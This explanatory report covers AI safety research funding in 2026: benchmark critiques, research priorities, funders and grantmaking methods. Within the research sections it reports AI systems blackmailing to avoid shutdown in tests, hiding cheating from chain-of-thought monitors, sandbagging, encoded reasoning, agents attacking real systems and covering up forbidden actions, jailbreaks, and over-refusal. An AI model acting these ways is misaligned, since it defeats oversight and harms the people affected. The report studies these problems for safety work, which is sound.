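| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
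| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated attacks | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half the benchmarks were closely tied to general ability. A company could improve its TruthfulQA result just by training a bigger model and then announce that it had made AI more truthful. The bias benchmark in the table was less closely tied to general ability than MT-Bench, which researchers use to measure alignment with human preferences.

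The design of a calibration score can greatly affect how closely it tracks accuracy. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the predicted probabilities and what turned out to be true. It equals the calibration error plus a second term that shrinks as the model answers more questions correctly, so it also rewards accuracy. Among the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

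A high correlation suggests that ordinary progress will improve a property, which is a reason for donors to spend their money elsewhere even if the property is important. A particular safety technique may still be useful, and researchers can test it by applying it to one model and comparing the results before and after. Ren and colleagues counter that researchers tend to abandon such controls once a benchmark becomes popular.

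A strongly negative correlation with capability also needs careful interpretation. WMDP ranks models in nearly the reverse order of their capability, so the weakest models look the safest. It is therefore a reasonable way to check whether someone has removed dangerous knowledge from a model, but a poor guide to which model to buy.

### What later audits found

Those percentages describe models from 2024 and earlier and are now mostly of historical interest. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) collected results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour still correlated more strongly with ability benchmarks than with one another. Tests with the same safety label often ranked the models quite differently, so how safe a company's model looked could depend on which test the company chose.

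In one item from BBQ, a bias benchmark, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

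They also found that models that refused more of the harmful requests tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. A funder who rewarded refusals alone could pay for a model that refused nearly everything.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a similar flaw in R-Judge, which tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did. A program that called every record unsafe would score 0.69 out of 1, better than five of the 21 models they tested. It would score this well because 52.7% of the records are unsafe and the scoring rule gives no direct credit for recognising a harmless one.

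Their other results suggest that general ability does little to prevent some kinds of misbehaviour. A combined score on two knowledge tests correlated at 0.60 with success at simulated retail tasks, but at only 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). In fictional scenarios that tempted models to blackmail someone or leak information, the more knowledgeable models behaved worse (−0.44), although the correlation weakened to −0.16 when the analysis included 40 models. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more. If that holds up, ordinary progress won't solve these problems, which makes them good candidates for a donor to fund.

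A benchmark's scores could be independent of a model's ability and still reveal little about harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for known risks and 79% relied on pass or fail rates. They suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests a model fails to refuse by how often users make them. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 98% of requests about self-harm and 95% of hateful ones. People also made hateful requests more often, so the estimated exposure to harm from them was about six times as high as from self-harm requests.

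Benchmark developers interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) often didn't know whether anyone used their work. A funder considering a new benchmark could ask who has agreed to use it and, as Ren and colleagues recommend, how closely its results correlate with general ability.

### Safety's share of AI research

Estimates of how much AI research concerns safety depend heavily on how safety is defined. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks scientific publications, uses a deliberately broad definition. This definition includes work on bias, robustness and explaining AI decisions, but not general gains in accuracy or efficiency, according to ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research.

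Newer data cover 2019 to 2024. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with American authors, 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. ETO also lists 459,932 AI articles of all kinds with Chinese authors, a quarter of the world total, which implies about 1.8 million. Safety articles would then be about 3% of all AI articles. Some of the apparent rise may come from changes to the database. By comparison, ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts the share for medical uses of AI at roughly 10%.

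Safety's share of papers is higher at the top machine learning conferences, even under a narrower definition. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to sort 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS by title and abstract, and counted fairness and reliability separately from safety. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of the total in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026 (not yet including NeurIPS). The share is higher than ETO's partly because these conferences focus on how AI systems work, while ETO's total includes a lot of applied research.

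Nearly half of those safety papers are about interpretability or alignment training, the areas where differential progress is hardest to judge. Ren and colleagues left interpretability out of their study because it had no well-established benchmarks. So the 8.3% figure is better evidence that safety research has become respectable than that this share of the field's work is reducing the risk.

Even a rough estimate of the share of AI companies' own research that counts as safety research is hard to find. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) tried to estimate it from their publications. A commenter on the post objected that frontier labs rarely share research that would improve their best models, though many still publish safety work that is commercially useful. A lab could therefore raise the safety share of its publications by keeping more of its capabilities research secret.

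## The kinds of safety research that funders support

Staff counts help measure companies' safety efforts even when their research is unpublished. According to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), safety teams made up less than 5% of the staff at each of five large AI companies, and less than 1% at one of them. These teams have the best access to the newest models. Outside funders can therefore contribute most by supporting research that companies have little reason to do, or research whose results need independent verification.

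### Interpretability

The most ambitious aim of interpretability researchers has been to break a whole model into parts that people can understand and to describe how the parts work together.

Two leading interpretability teams have become less ambitious. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from full reverse-engineering towards practical problems on which it could measure progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now favours work likely to help within 18 months. One reason is that Anthropic has real misbehaviour by its models to investigate, including attacks on real people's computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time.

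One tool for this is the Jacobian lens. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Researchers calculate how a small change in one layer's activations would affect what comes out at the end. The resulting table of sensitivities is a Jacobian. They average it over N positions in a large body of text:

J = (J₁ + J₂ + … + J_N) / N

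This gives them a fixed way to translate that layer's activations into words, so they can see which concepts the model is using partway through its work.

Some positions are so noisy that they spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, therefore sorted the activations into clusters, fitted a Jacobian to each cluster and learned how much weight to give each one. The learned weights mostly exclude the clusters that give poor readings. The new lens picked up the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions. Ayonrinde led the project on an Anthropic fellowship. The code and a demonstration on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model are public.

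Since the labs already pay for a lot of interpretability research, a donor has a better case for funding independent checks and neglected methods than for adding to the most popular ones. Coefficient Giving noted in its 2025 *Request for Proposals*, issued under its old name, Open Philanthropy, that researchers had found few cases in which interpretability beat methods that only look at a model from outside. It therefore asked for realistic applications, and for alternatives to sparse autoencoders, the most widely studied way of splitting activations into simpler components.

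### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or a second model can monitor this text for signs of trouble, and it is much easier to read than the model's internal activations. For example, if a model writes that it will edit the test instead of fixing the program, the monitor can spot the problem with little knowledge of how neural networks work.

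In its 2025 work on monitoring reasoning models, OpenAI penalised a model during training for thoughts that showed an intent to cheat. The model learned to hide its intent while still cheating.

A model can avoid such a penalty either by no longer cheating or by leaving the cheating out of its reasoning. A monitor that reads only the reasoning can't distinguish the two, so anyone relying on it could think the training had worked. This is a good reason for labs not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

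Even a lab that avoids such penalties may gradually lose the ability to monitor its models this way. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, a chain of thought that shows nothing wrong becomes weaker evidence of good behaviour. This is one of Lindsey's main reasons for wanting tools that inspect activations directly.

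The labs can study their own models' reasoning in full, and they don't need donations to refrain from training on it. Outsiders can still use open models to study when written reasoning stops meaning what it appears to mean. Coefficient Giving especially wanted work on encoded reasoning, in which ordinary words carry a hidden message. It was also interested in models designed to be weak in a single pass through their layers but much stronger when they reason at length in writing. A company would probably adopt such a design only if it reduced performance very little, so it is reasonable for a donor to fund the first attempts.

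### Tests for dangerous abilities and outside audits

Before releasing a model, a developer needs to know whether it could help someone make a pathogen or break into a computer network. Evaluators test the model on tasks that require the relevant skills, and they also put it in situations that might lead it to misbehave. A low score on a skills test is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could, so Coefficient Giving asked for research on whether models can "sandbag", meaning deliberately do worse on a test to avoid raising concern.

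Rare failures are hard to find even in a model that isn't deceptive. Suppose it behaves dangerously with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when n is about 3/p. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, evaluators would need about three million tests without a failure, and a popular model might have that many conversations in a morning. The tests would also have to resemble real use.

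One of Coefficient Giving's favourite topics in 2025 was estimating the probability of bad outputs that are too rare to turn up in random samples. Researchers would try to do this using what they know about the structure of a model's activations.

The case for outside funding is unusually strong here, because a company that wants to sell a model has a reason to stop testing once the results look good. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit, helped conduct an independent investigation. Redwood depends on philanthropy (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*).

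Outsiders also grade the companies. Arb Research averaged three sets of safety ratings and found that the best of the five companies scored 51% and the bottom two scored 17%. These ratings probably depend heavily on what each company publishes, so a secretive company could deserve a higher score, or a much lower one. An auditor with access to the models could learn more, but neither a grant nor a rating can force a company to provide that access.

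### Training that shapes a model's values

Tests also become less informative once developers train on them. Anthropic ran into this problem while trying to stop its models from blackmailing people. In earlier fictional scenarios, models from several companies had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. It measured how often the model misbehaved, on average, in scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

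| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples that also discuss ethics and values | about 29 million | about 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

A token is a word or part of a word. The second row is surprising because misbehaviour fell by only about a third, even though all of the roughly 10,000 examples showed an AI doing the right thing in a situation very like the test. Adding the reasons for doing the right thing reduced misbehaviour far more.

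The advice data worked best for its size. In these conversations a person faces the dilemma and the AI only helps them think about it, so they look quite unlike the test, where the AI itself has to act. Models trained on them also did better on a broader automated audit. Training directly on imitation test scenarios lowered the misbehavior score on the test but did not improve audit results. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it hides the symptom that developers would otherwise have noticed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models.

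They attribute the blackmail to the original safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations, whereas the blackmail scenarios let the model use tools and act by itself. In this unfamiliar setting, the model may have continued the scenario as if it were a story, and many stories about AI end badly. Consistent with this, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude (its statement of how the model should behave and why), together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

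Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because the May experiments include a clear case of training that failed to carry over, and their successes were on older models in invented scenarios. The experiments show that some methods generalise much better than others, but not that any of them generalises far enough for a much more capable model acting in the real world.

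Companies should pay for most research on training models to behave well, because they need such models to sell and only they can adjust how their best models are trained. Outside money is more useful for writing tests that aren't used in training. Coefficient Giving's *help us find founders for new ai safety projects* also lists better model specifications, documents of the same type as Claude's constitution, as a gap where the funder gets few promising applications. People outside the companies have an interest in what those documents say.

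### Mathematical guarantees and corrigibility

The new Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) argues that researchers should design safety into systems from the start, because a proof can cover every case at once, which no number of tests can do. Its founders, who include cryptographers, hope to do for safety what cryptography did for secrecy, by replacing a vague idea with an exact definition and then building mechanisms that provably meet it.

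Proofs about ordinary software have recently become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found. A computer checks each proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. Experts using older methods needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating system kernel, seL4.

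Each of these theorems is precise and limited, such as a proof that certain programs built from one library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Memory errors have an exact definition, but nobody has a comparable definition of deceiving a user or seizing power, and a proof based on a bad definition could give false confidence. If AI can now do much of the proving, the scarce skill is probably deciding what to prove, so a donor might do better to fund work on definitions than work on proofs.

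Until recently, few donors would have put much money into this kind of theory. *Funded projects*, from the British government research agency ARIA, now lists teams in formal verification and category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) announced the funder's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that will do "rigorous alignment research" under Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving also gave $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, set up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into the field. Outside money matters a lot for such theory because companies can't sell results such as definitions.

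Theorists have had particular trouble with *corrigibility*, the property of accepting correction and shutdown. An agent that chooses whatever it expects to score highest has a reason to disable its shutdown button if it expects to score higher by continuing to run than by being shut down. If it expects to score higher by being shut down, it has a reason to press the button itself. A designer could try to keep the two scores exactly equal, but then the agent would have no reason to spend effort keeping the button working or putting one into the agents it builds.

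Real language models don't simply maximise a score, so training may make them accept shutdown well enough in practice. The problem becomes more worrying as systems get better at pursuing goals over long periods. It receives very little funding. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a public grants platform, the Corrigibility Research Fund gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round and has since paid $75,000 in prizes. Resolution's grant is several hundred times that total, though some of it could go to the same problem.

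### Many interacting agents

Most safety tests examine one model at a time, but companies increasingly run many agents together, and the OpenAI incident involved a swarm. Agents that behave well alone might still copy each other's mistakes, compete destructively or work together towards something nobody asked for. A group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. Ten agents have 45 pairs and a thousand have nearly half a million, so evaluators can't test every pair in a large group.

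Researchers can run groups of agents in simulated settings and vary the rules, the incentives and what the agents can see of each other. They can also study how agents communicate. In September 2026, Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, released GlossoGen, a platform for studying the languages that agents develop among themselves. If those languages drift away from English, the agents will be harder to monitor, much as a single model is when its reasoning is encoded.

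The field has so far produced more plans than results. Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, ARIA and two other funders together offered up to $10 million for multi-agent research in 2026, but Manifund found no announced awards by 1 November. Outside funding seems well suited to this subject because agents that meet on the internet will often belong to different companies, and no single company is responsible for their interactions. The weakness of the approach is that a simulation with a few dozen agents may not show the behaviour that appears among thousands.

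### Security and governance research

A lab's precautions achieve little if someone steals its model and removes the safeguards, so security researchers try to protect models from theft. They also try to make models harder to misuse once they are available to everyone. Thinking Machines, a company that publishes its models' weights (the internal values that determine how they behave), offers researchers credits worth up to $50,000 (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). One question it wants them to answer is whether training can improve the skills defenders need, such as detecting attacks, without equally improving the skills attackers need. Funders also support research on containing models that their developers don't trust, by limiting what the models can do and monitoring them.

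Governance researchers work on rules for AI labs. Many proposed rules, including any agreement to slow down, depend on outsiders being able to check what a lab is doing, but labs don't want to reveal their secrets. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May 2026 meeting where more than 100 researchers and engineers worked on this problem. When Anthropic decided early that year not to release its Mythos model to the public, outsiders could see the decision but would need other evidence to check Anthropic's reasons.

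The workshop discussed recomputation, in which an inspector repeats part of a lab's calculation and compares the answers. If a lab falsified 1% of the steps in its records, an inspector who repeated 300 steps chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). The lab could still avoid detection by doing the forbidden work on computers that don't appear in the records. The workshop also covered sensors and zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it.

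Companies have a strong commercial reason to guard their models, so donors can leave much ordinary security to them. But companies have less reason to pay for tools that would let a regulator or competitor inspect them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by the entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn, has offered a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between frontier labs. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, plans a division to develop ways to verify developers' safety claims, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

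Coefficient Giving says it lacks promising applicants for policy development and advocacy in important but neglected countries. Even an excellent design for a rule has no effect until a government or company adopts it. But research on inspection would be very useful if governments suddenly wanted an agreement and needed a way to enforce it within months.

### Using AI to do safety research

If AI can do research, donors might be able to fund far more safety work than the few trained people could produce. AI already does some of this work. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, Claude wrote the dilemmas, criticised them and rewrote the draft answers to fit its constitution. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The researchers had chosen the question and built the tests, so Claude was doing a well-defined job under supervision.

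Those tests also produced a number that showed how much Claude's rewriting had helped. A lot of alignment research has no such number. An AI could write hundreds of plausible papers on why a future system will be honest, and people might spend years finding the mistakes. The AI might also have the faults it was supposed to study.

Automation therefore looks most promising where results are easy to check. For example, a computer can check a formal proof, and new tests can show whether a training method works. Claude's successful work on the software libraries was also easy to check.

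Outside researchers need funding for automated safety research because running powerful models is expensive. The Center for AI Safety says in *Compute Cluster* that this expense keeps many people outside industry from doing advanced safety research, and it lends them time on 80 specialised chips. Coefficient Giving now encourages its grantees to request bigger computing budgets. But the labs can automate their own research with better models and far more computers, and they can use the same tools to advance capabilities. Funding automated safety research lowers the risk only if safety gets a larger share of the extra effort than it otherwise would have.

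### What the funders' lists have in common

The most detailed list of research areas is Coefficient Giving's from 2025. It has 21 areas in five groups, and marks those the staff most wanted to fund and those for which they set a high bar.

| Group | Areas | Favourites | High bar | One of the areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking models to find their weaknesses | 5 | 4 | 0 | Planting a hidden fault to see if safety training removes it |
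| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | 0 | Models that fake good behaviour during training |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 | Useful applications of interpretability |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 | Estimating the probability of rare misbehaviour |
| Other approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 | New plans for aligning superintelligence |

Coefficient Giving mostly favoured experiments that a small team could run on existing models. It wanted methods that would still work on a superintelligence, but it set a high bar for entirely new plans to align one and for conceptual work on the risks. It acknowledged that its list of research areas leaned towards subjects its staff already knew.

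By September 2026 Coefficient Giving's emphasis had changed. Its largest grant went to a new organisation for alignment research, and its *Project Tailwind* called for founders to take on problems that "no one owns". Tailwind's models are institutions in other industries, such as aviation's accident investigators and finance's independent auditors. A researcher can answer the 2025 call with an experiment, but answering Tailwind means being willing to spend years building an organisation. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns applicants that the outcome they are working towards, preventing a catastrophe, is nearly impossible to measure.

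Schmidt Sciences, which concentrates on academic research, issued three funding calls in 2026, on the science of trustworthy AI, interpretability and multi-agent safety. Coefficient Giving's 2025 list covers interactions between agents only within other topics, such as hidden messages between models.

The Alignment Project, a pooled fund run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), supports research from a wider range of disciplines. UK AISI chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications, in fields that include mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. It seems to be betting that some of the ideas missing from safety research already exist in other fields.

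The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which came out of a 2025 conference of researchers from universities, companies and governments, divides technical work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after their release. It isn't a call for proposals, and nearly everything the funders want would fit under one of those headings, so it is less useful as a guide to what to fund next than as evidence that people from different countries can agree on how to divide up the research.

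Interpretability appears most consistently among funders' priorities. It takes up much of Coefficient Giving's list, has its own call from Schmidt Sciences, and is one of the subjects of AI Forge, a joint programme of two American government agencies. The labs also spend money on it, so its popularity is a weak reason to give it more. The funders aren't fully independent of each other either. According to Manifund, JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, also advises Schmidt Sciences on trustworthy AI. The fund and Schmidt Sciences both back the Alignment Project, as do Anthropic and OpenAI.

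Funders disagree most sharply over how much to rely on technical research. Tallinn's priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits on AI, liability laws, certification of data centres and off-switches. Coefficient Giving also supports governance work, but it invited those proposals separately from its technical ones, in *Request for Proposals: AI Governance*, which had a January 2026 deadline. A donor who expects alignment research to succeed in time can reasonably favour the technical lists, while one who doubts it has more reason to pay for restrictions and for the inspection research that would make them enforceable.

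## Who pays for safety research and how grants are decided

A few very rich people pay for most of the safety work done outside the AI companies. Manifund's bulletin of 1 November 2026 lists 13 funders, whose expected giving for the year totals about $1.85 billion, up from roughly $570 million in 2025.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Takes general applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | No, but publishes calls |
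| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250m | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | No |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | No |
| Astralis Foundation | not known | $100m | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | $45m | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | No |
| BlueDot Impact, GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund and Transformative AI Fund | about $7m | $33m | Yes |

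Many of these figures are estimates. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but by November it had not published a list of them. The $200 million figure for Longview, which advises wealthy donors, comes from a recruitment page that Longview has since taken down. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit that also covers animal welfare. Some money may appear twice, for example when Coefficient gives to BlueDot and BlueDot passes it on in small grants.

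Coefficient also reports the amounts it commits, and its larger grants often cover several years. For example, it committed more than $70 million to Redwood Research over two years and $68 million to Epoch AI over three. These funders also fund training, policy work and journalism, in addition to research.

Funding for safety research has grown so much that even a large error in these figures would not hide the growth. In 2023 the field's three main funds gave about $80 million in total, including about $46 million from Open Philanthropy, which was later renamed Coefficient Giving. By its own count, Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it committed another $352 million in August 2026 alone.

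### Governments, computing power and AI fortunes

Government grant programmes are much smaller, although governments also pay for their own testing institutes. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has a little over £27 million, some of it from companies and foundations. AI Forge, a joint programme of two American agencies, offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work. An earlier programme at the US National Science Foundation promised $20 million over 2023 and 2024, and a quarter of that came from Open Philanthropy.

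Some companies give computing power. In October 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA promised computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That averages $50 million a year, nearly as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives, but research groups can't use it to pay salaries.

The largest potential source of funding is the wealth of people who own shares in AI companies. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and ended its first day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). In May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had estimated the combined philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion. Giving away 10% of that a year would provide $37 billion annually, according to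 TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

That estimate covers every cause from cancer research to animal welfare, but a twentieth of it would double current funding for AI safety. Nobody knows how much will arrive. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, asked Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, how large his organisation might become. Berger had "basically no idea", because Anthropic's donors are a collection of individuals. That was in September. The flotation has since made these donors richer on paper, but it hasn't settled where they will give.

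### Search, open calls and regranting

Most of this money isn't available through general applications. The six funders that accept them expect to give $142 million in 2026, about 8% of the total. Coefficient also publishes calls for proposals on particular subjects, but it finds most of its grantees through its own research. Macroscopic doesn't answer most proposals it receives, and the OpenAI Foundation has no application process for safety work.

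In a staff-led search, a grantmaker decides what is missing, finds someone to start it and helps them set it up. Muehlhauser (2026), who leads one of Coefficient's AI teams, writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that Coefficient has moved towards this method because it receives few good applications for some of the most important gaps. Searching takes far more staff time per dollar than reading applications, and Coefficient closed one of its open calls to free up time for it.

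Coefficient has also made its decisions faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient approved the $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. Quick decisions help founders who are deciding whether to leave a job, but the approval process also means that two people can decide a very large grant.

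An open call can reach people the funder has never heard of, but someone has to review the applications. The new platform grantmaking.ai received 581 applications for $1 million and funded 33 of them, at about $30,000 each. BlueDot's smallest grants require an application of about 15 minutes and take five days on average. It has made 1,181 of these grants, averaging about $3,000. By contrast, Schmidt Sciences had announced no winners from its three 2026 calls by November, although two of the decisions were due in the summer.

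In regranting, a funder gives budgets to chosen individuals, who can make grants without asking a committee. Manifund works this way and publishes the proposals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives about 40 people budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 each for early grants. These grants also guarantee recipients a place in the fund's main round. A well-connected regrantor can act within days. But well-connected people tend to know each other, so applicants outside their circle may do no better than they would with a foundation's staff.

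### How several recommenders divide a budget

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a more unusual method called the S-Process, short for "simulation process". According to the fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*, the funders choose four to twelve recommenders, who read the applications and discuss them in a series of meetings. Each recommender estimates how valuable the first dollar to an organisation would be and how quickly that value falls as the organisation gets more money. The funders make similar estimates of how much they want to rely on each recommender. A program combines the two sets of estimates, and the funders make the final decisions.

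In a hypothetical example, a funder has $500,000 and two recommenders, A and B, who are considering organisations X, Y and Z.

- A values the first dollar to X at 10 and to Y at 7. Both values fall by 2 for every $100,000 the organisation has received. A sees no value in Z.
- B values X at 4, falling by 1, and Z at 9, falling by 3. B sees no value in Y.
- The funder values A's advice at 10 and B's at 9. Each value falls by 2 for every $100,000 that the recommender has directed.

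At each step, the recommender whom the funder currently values more gives $100,000 to the organisation that he or she currently values most.

| Step | Funder's value for A and B | Who chooses | That person's values for X, Y and Z | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 and 9 | A | 10, 7, 0 | X |
| 2 | 8 and 9 | B | 3, 0, 9 | Z |
| 3 | 8 and 7 | A | 8, 7, 0 | X |
| 4 | 6 and 7 | B | 2, 0, 6 | Z |
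| 5 | 6 and 5 | A | 6, 7, 0 | Y |

Z ends up with $200,000, as much as X, although A thought it was worthless. If the funder had averaged the two recommenders' values instead, X would have received $300,000 and Z only $100,000. The real program moves money in much smaller steps, and the fund adds an artificial recommender based on everybody's average, which slightly reduces this effect.

The method therefore favours projects that one person strongly supports over projects that everyone mildly likes. For example, in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), MIRI was to receive about $1.6 million, and 97% of that came from the three recommenders on the Freedom Track, a panel for applications concerned with freedom. The six recommenders on the Main Track, who included Nate Soares of MIRI, contributed only $46,000. Most of the grant was conditional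 on MIRI raising money from other donors.

The method makes budgets hard to predict. The fund expected the Freedom Track to recommend $2 million to $4 million in both 2025 and 2026. The track recommended $14 million in 2025 and $31 million in 2026, presumably because the funders chose to rely on its recommenders much more than planned.

### The trouble with the 2026 round

The fund recommended $63 million for 114 organisations in its 2026 round, its largest, but other aspects of the round went badly. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the process, can refuse to handle a grant if it thinks the likely harm outweighs the benefit. To help it decide, it asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants.

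The company had mistakenly told its recommenders early on that this panel could approve or veto grants. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), the chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, takes responsibility for the mistake. He also acknowledged delays and a backlash from some of the evaluators, and said the company had not handled some of the grants they recommended. After announcing the results, the fund withdrew the unpaid part of one researcher's grant because it objected to his public statements.

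The confusion mattered because the S-Process is meant to let one enthusiastic recommender get a project funded, and the company's power to refuse can block that project. There is a reasonable argument for that power. A method that protects unusual ideas can also fund something that eleven out of twelve recommenders believe is harmful, and the company worries about grants that would inflame public debate about AI. But people who spend months evaluating applications need to know beforehand who can overrule them.

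Panel members may also have conflicts of interest. Three of the four that agreed to be named, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, were recommended for about $2 million in funding between them in 2025. They also gave opinions on grants to organisations that may compete with them for money, and the company keeps each one's opinions confidential. These organisations probably know the field better than most outsiders, but the company could at least say whether panel members step aside when a competitor's grant comes up.

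### Dependence on a few donors

Coefficient accounts for more than half of the expected giving in 2026, and most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz is also providing $29 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round and agreed to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new fund that uses a similar method. Jaan Tallinn is the other main donor to both. So the 13 names on Manifund's list represent fewer independent sources of money than they seem to.

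AI safety research has already lost one large donor. Between February and August 2022, the FTX Future Fund gave AI safety projects an estimated $32 million. The cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt that November, and many recipients had to return money. Nobody expects Coefficient to collapse, but it could change its priorities, and some organisations would then have no other source of funding. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the new organisation Resolution has no other funder for now but hopes to find some later.

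Dependence can also affect what people are willing to say. A researcher who thinks Coefficient's strategy is mistaken has a reason to keep quiet if Coefficient pays the salaries. This influence is hard to measure because it can work without the funder threatening anyone.

Berger answers that much of the field would not exist without philanthropy. He told Smith that this was clearly true of the infrastructure around Redwood, which helped investigate the OpenAI incident, and that government was not going to move as fast. He is probably right about the past, since so few others were willing to pay. But now that other donors are interested, his argument is a weaker reason to keep the current funding arrangement.

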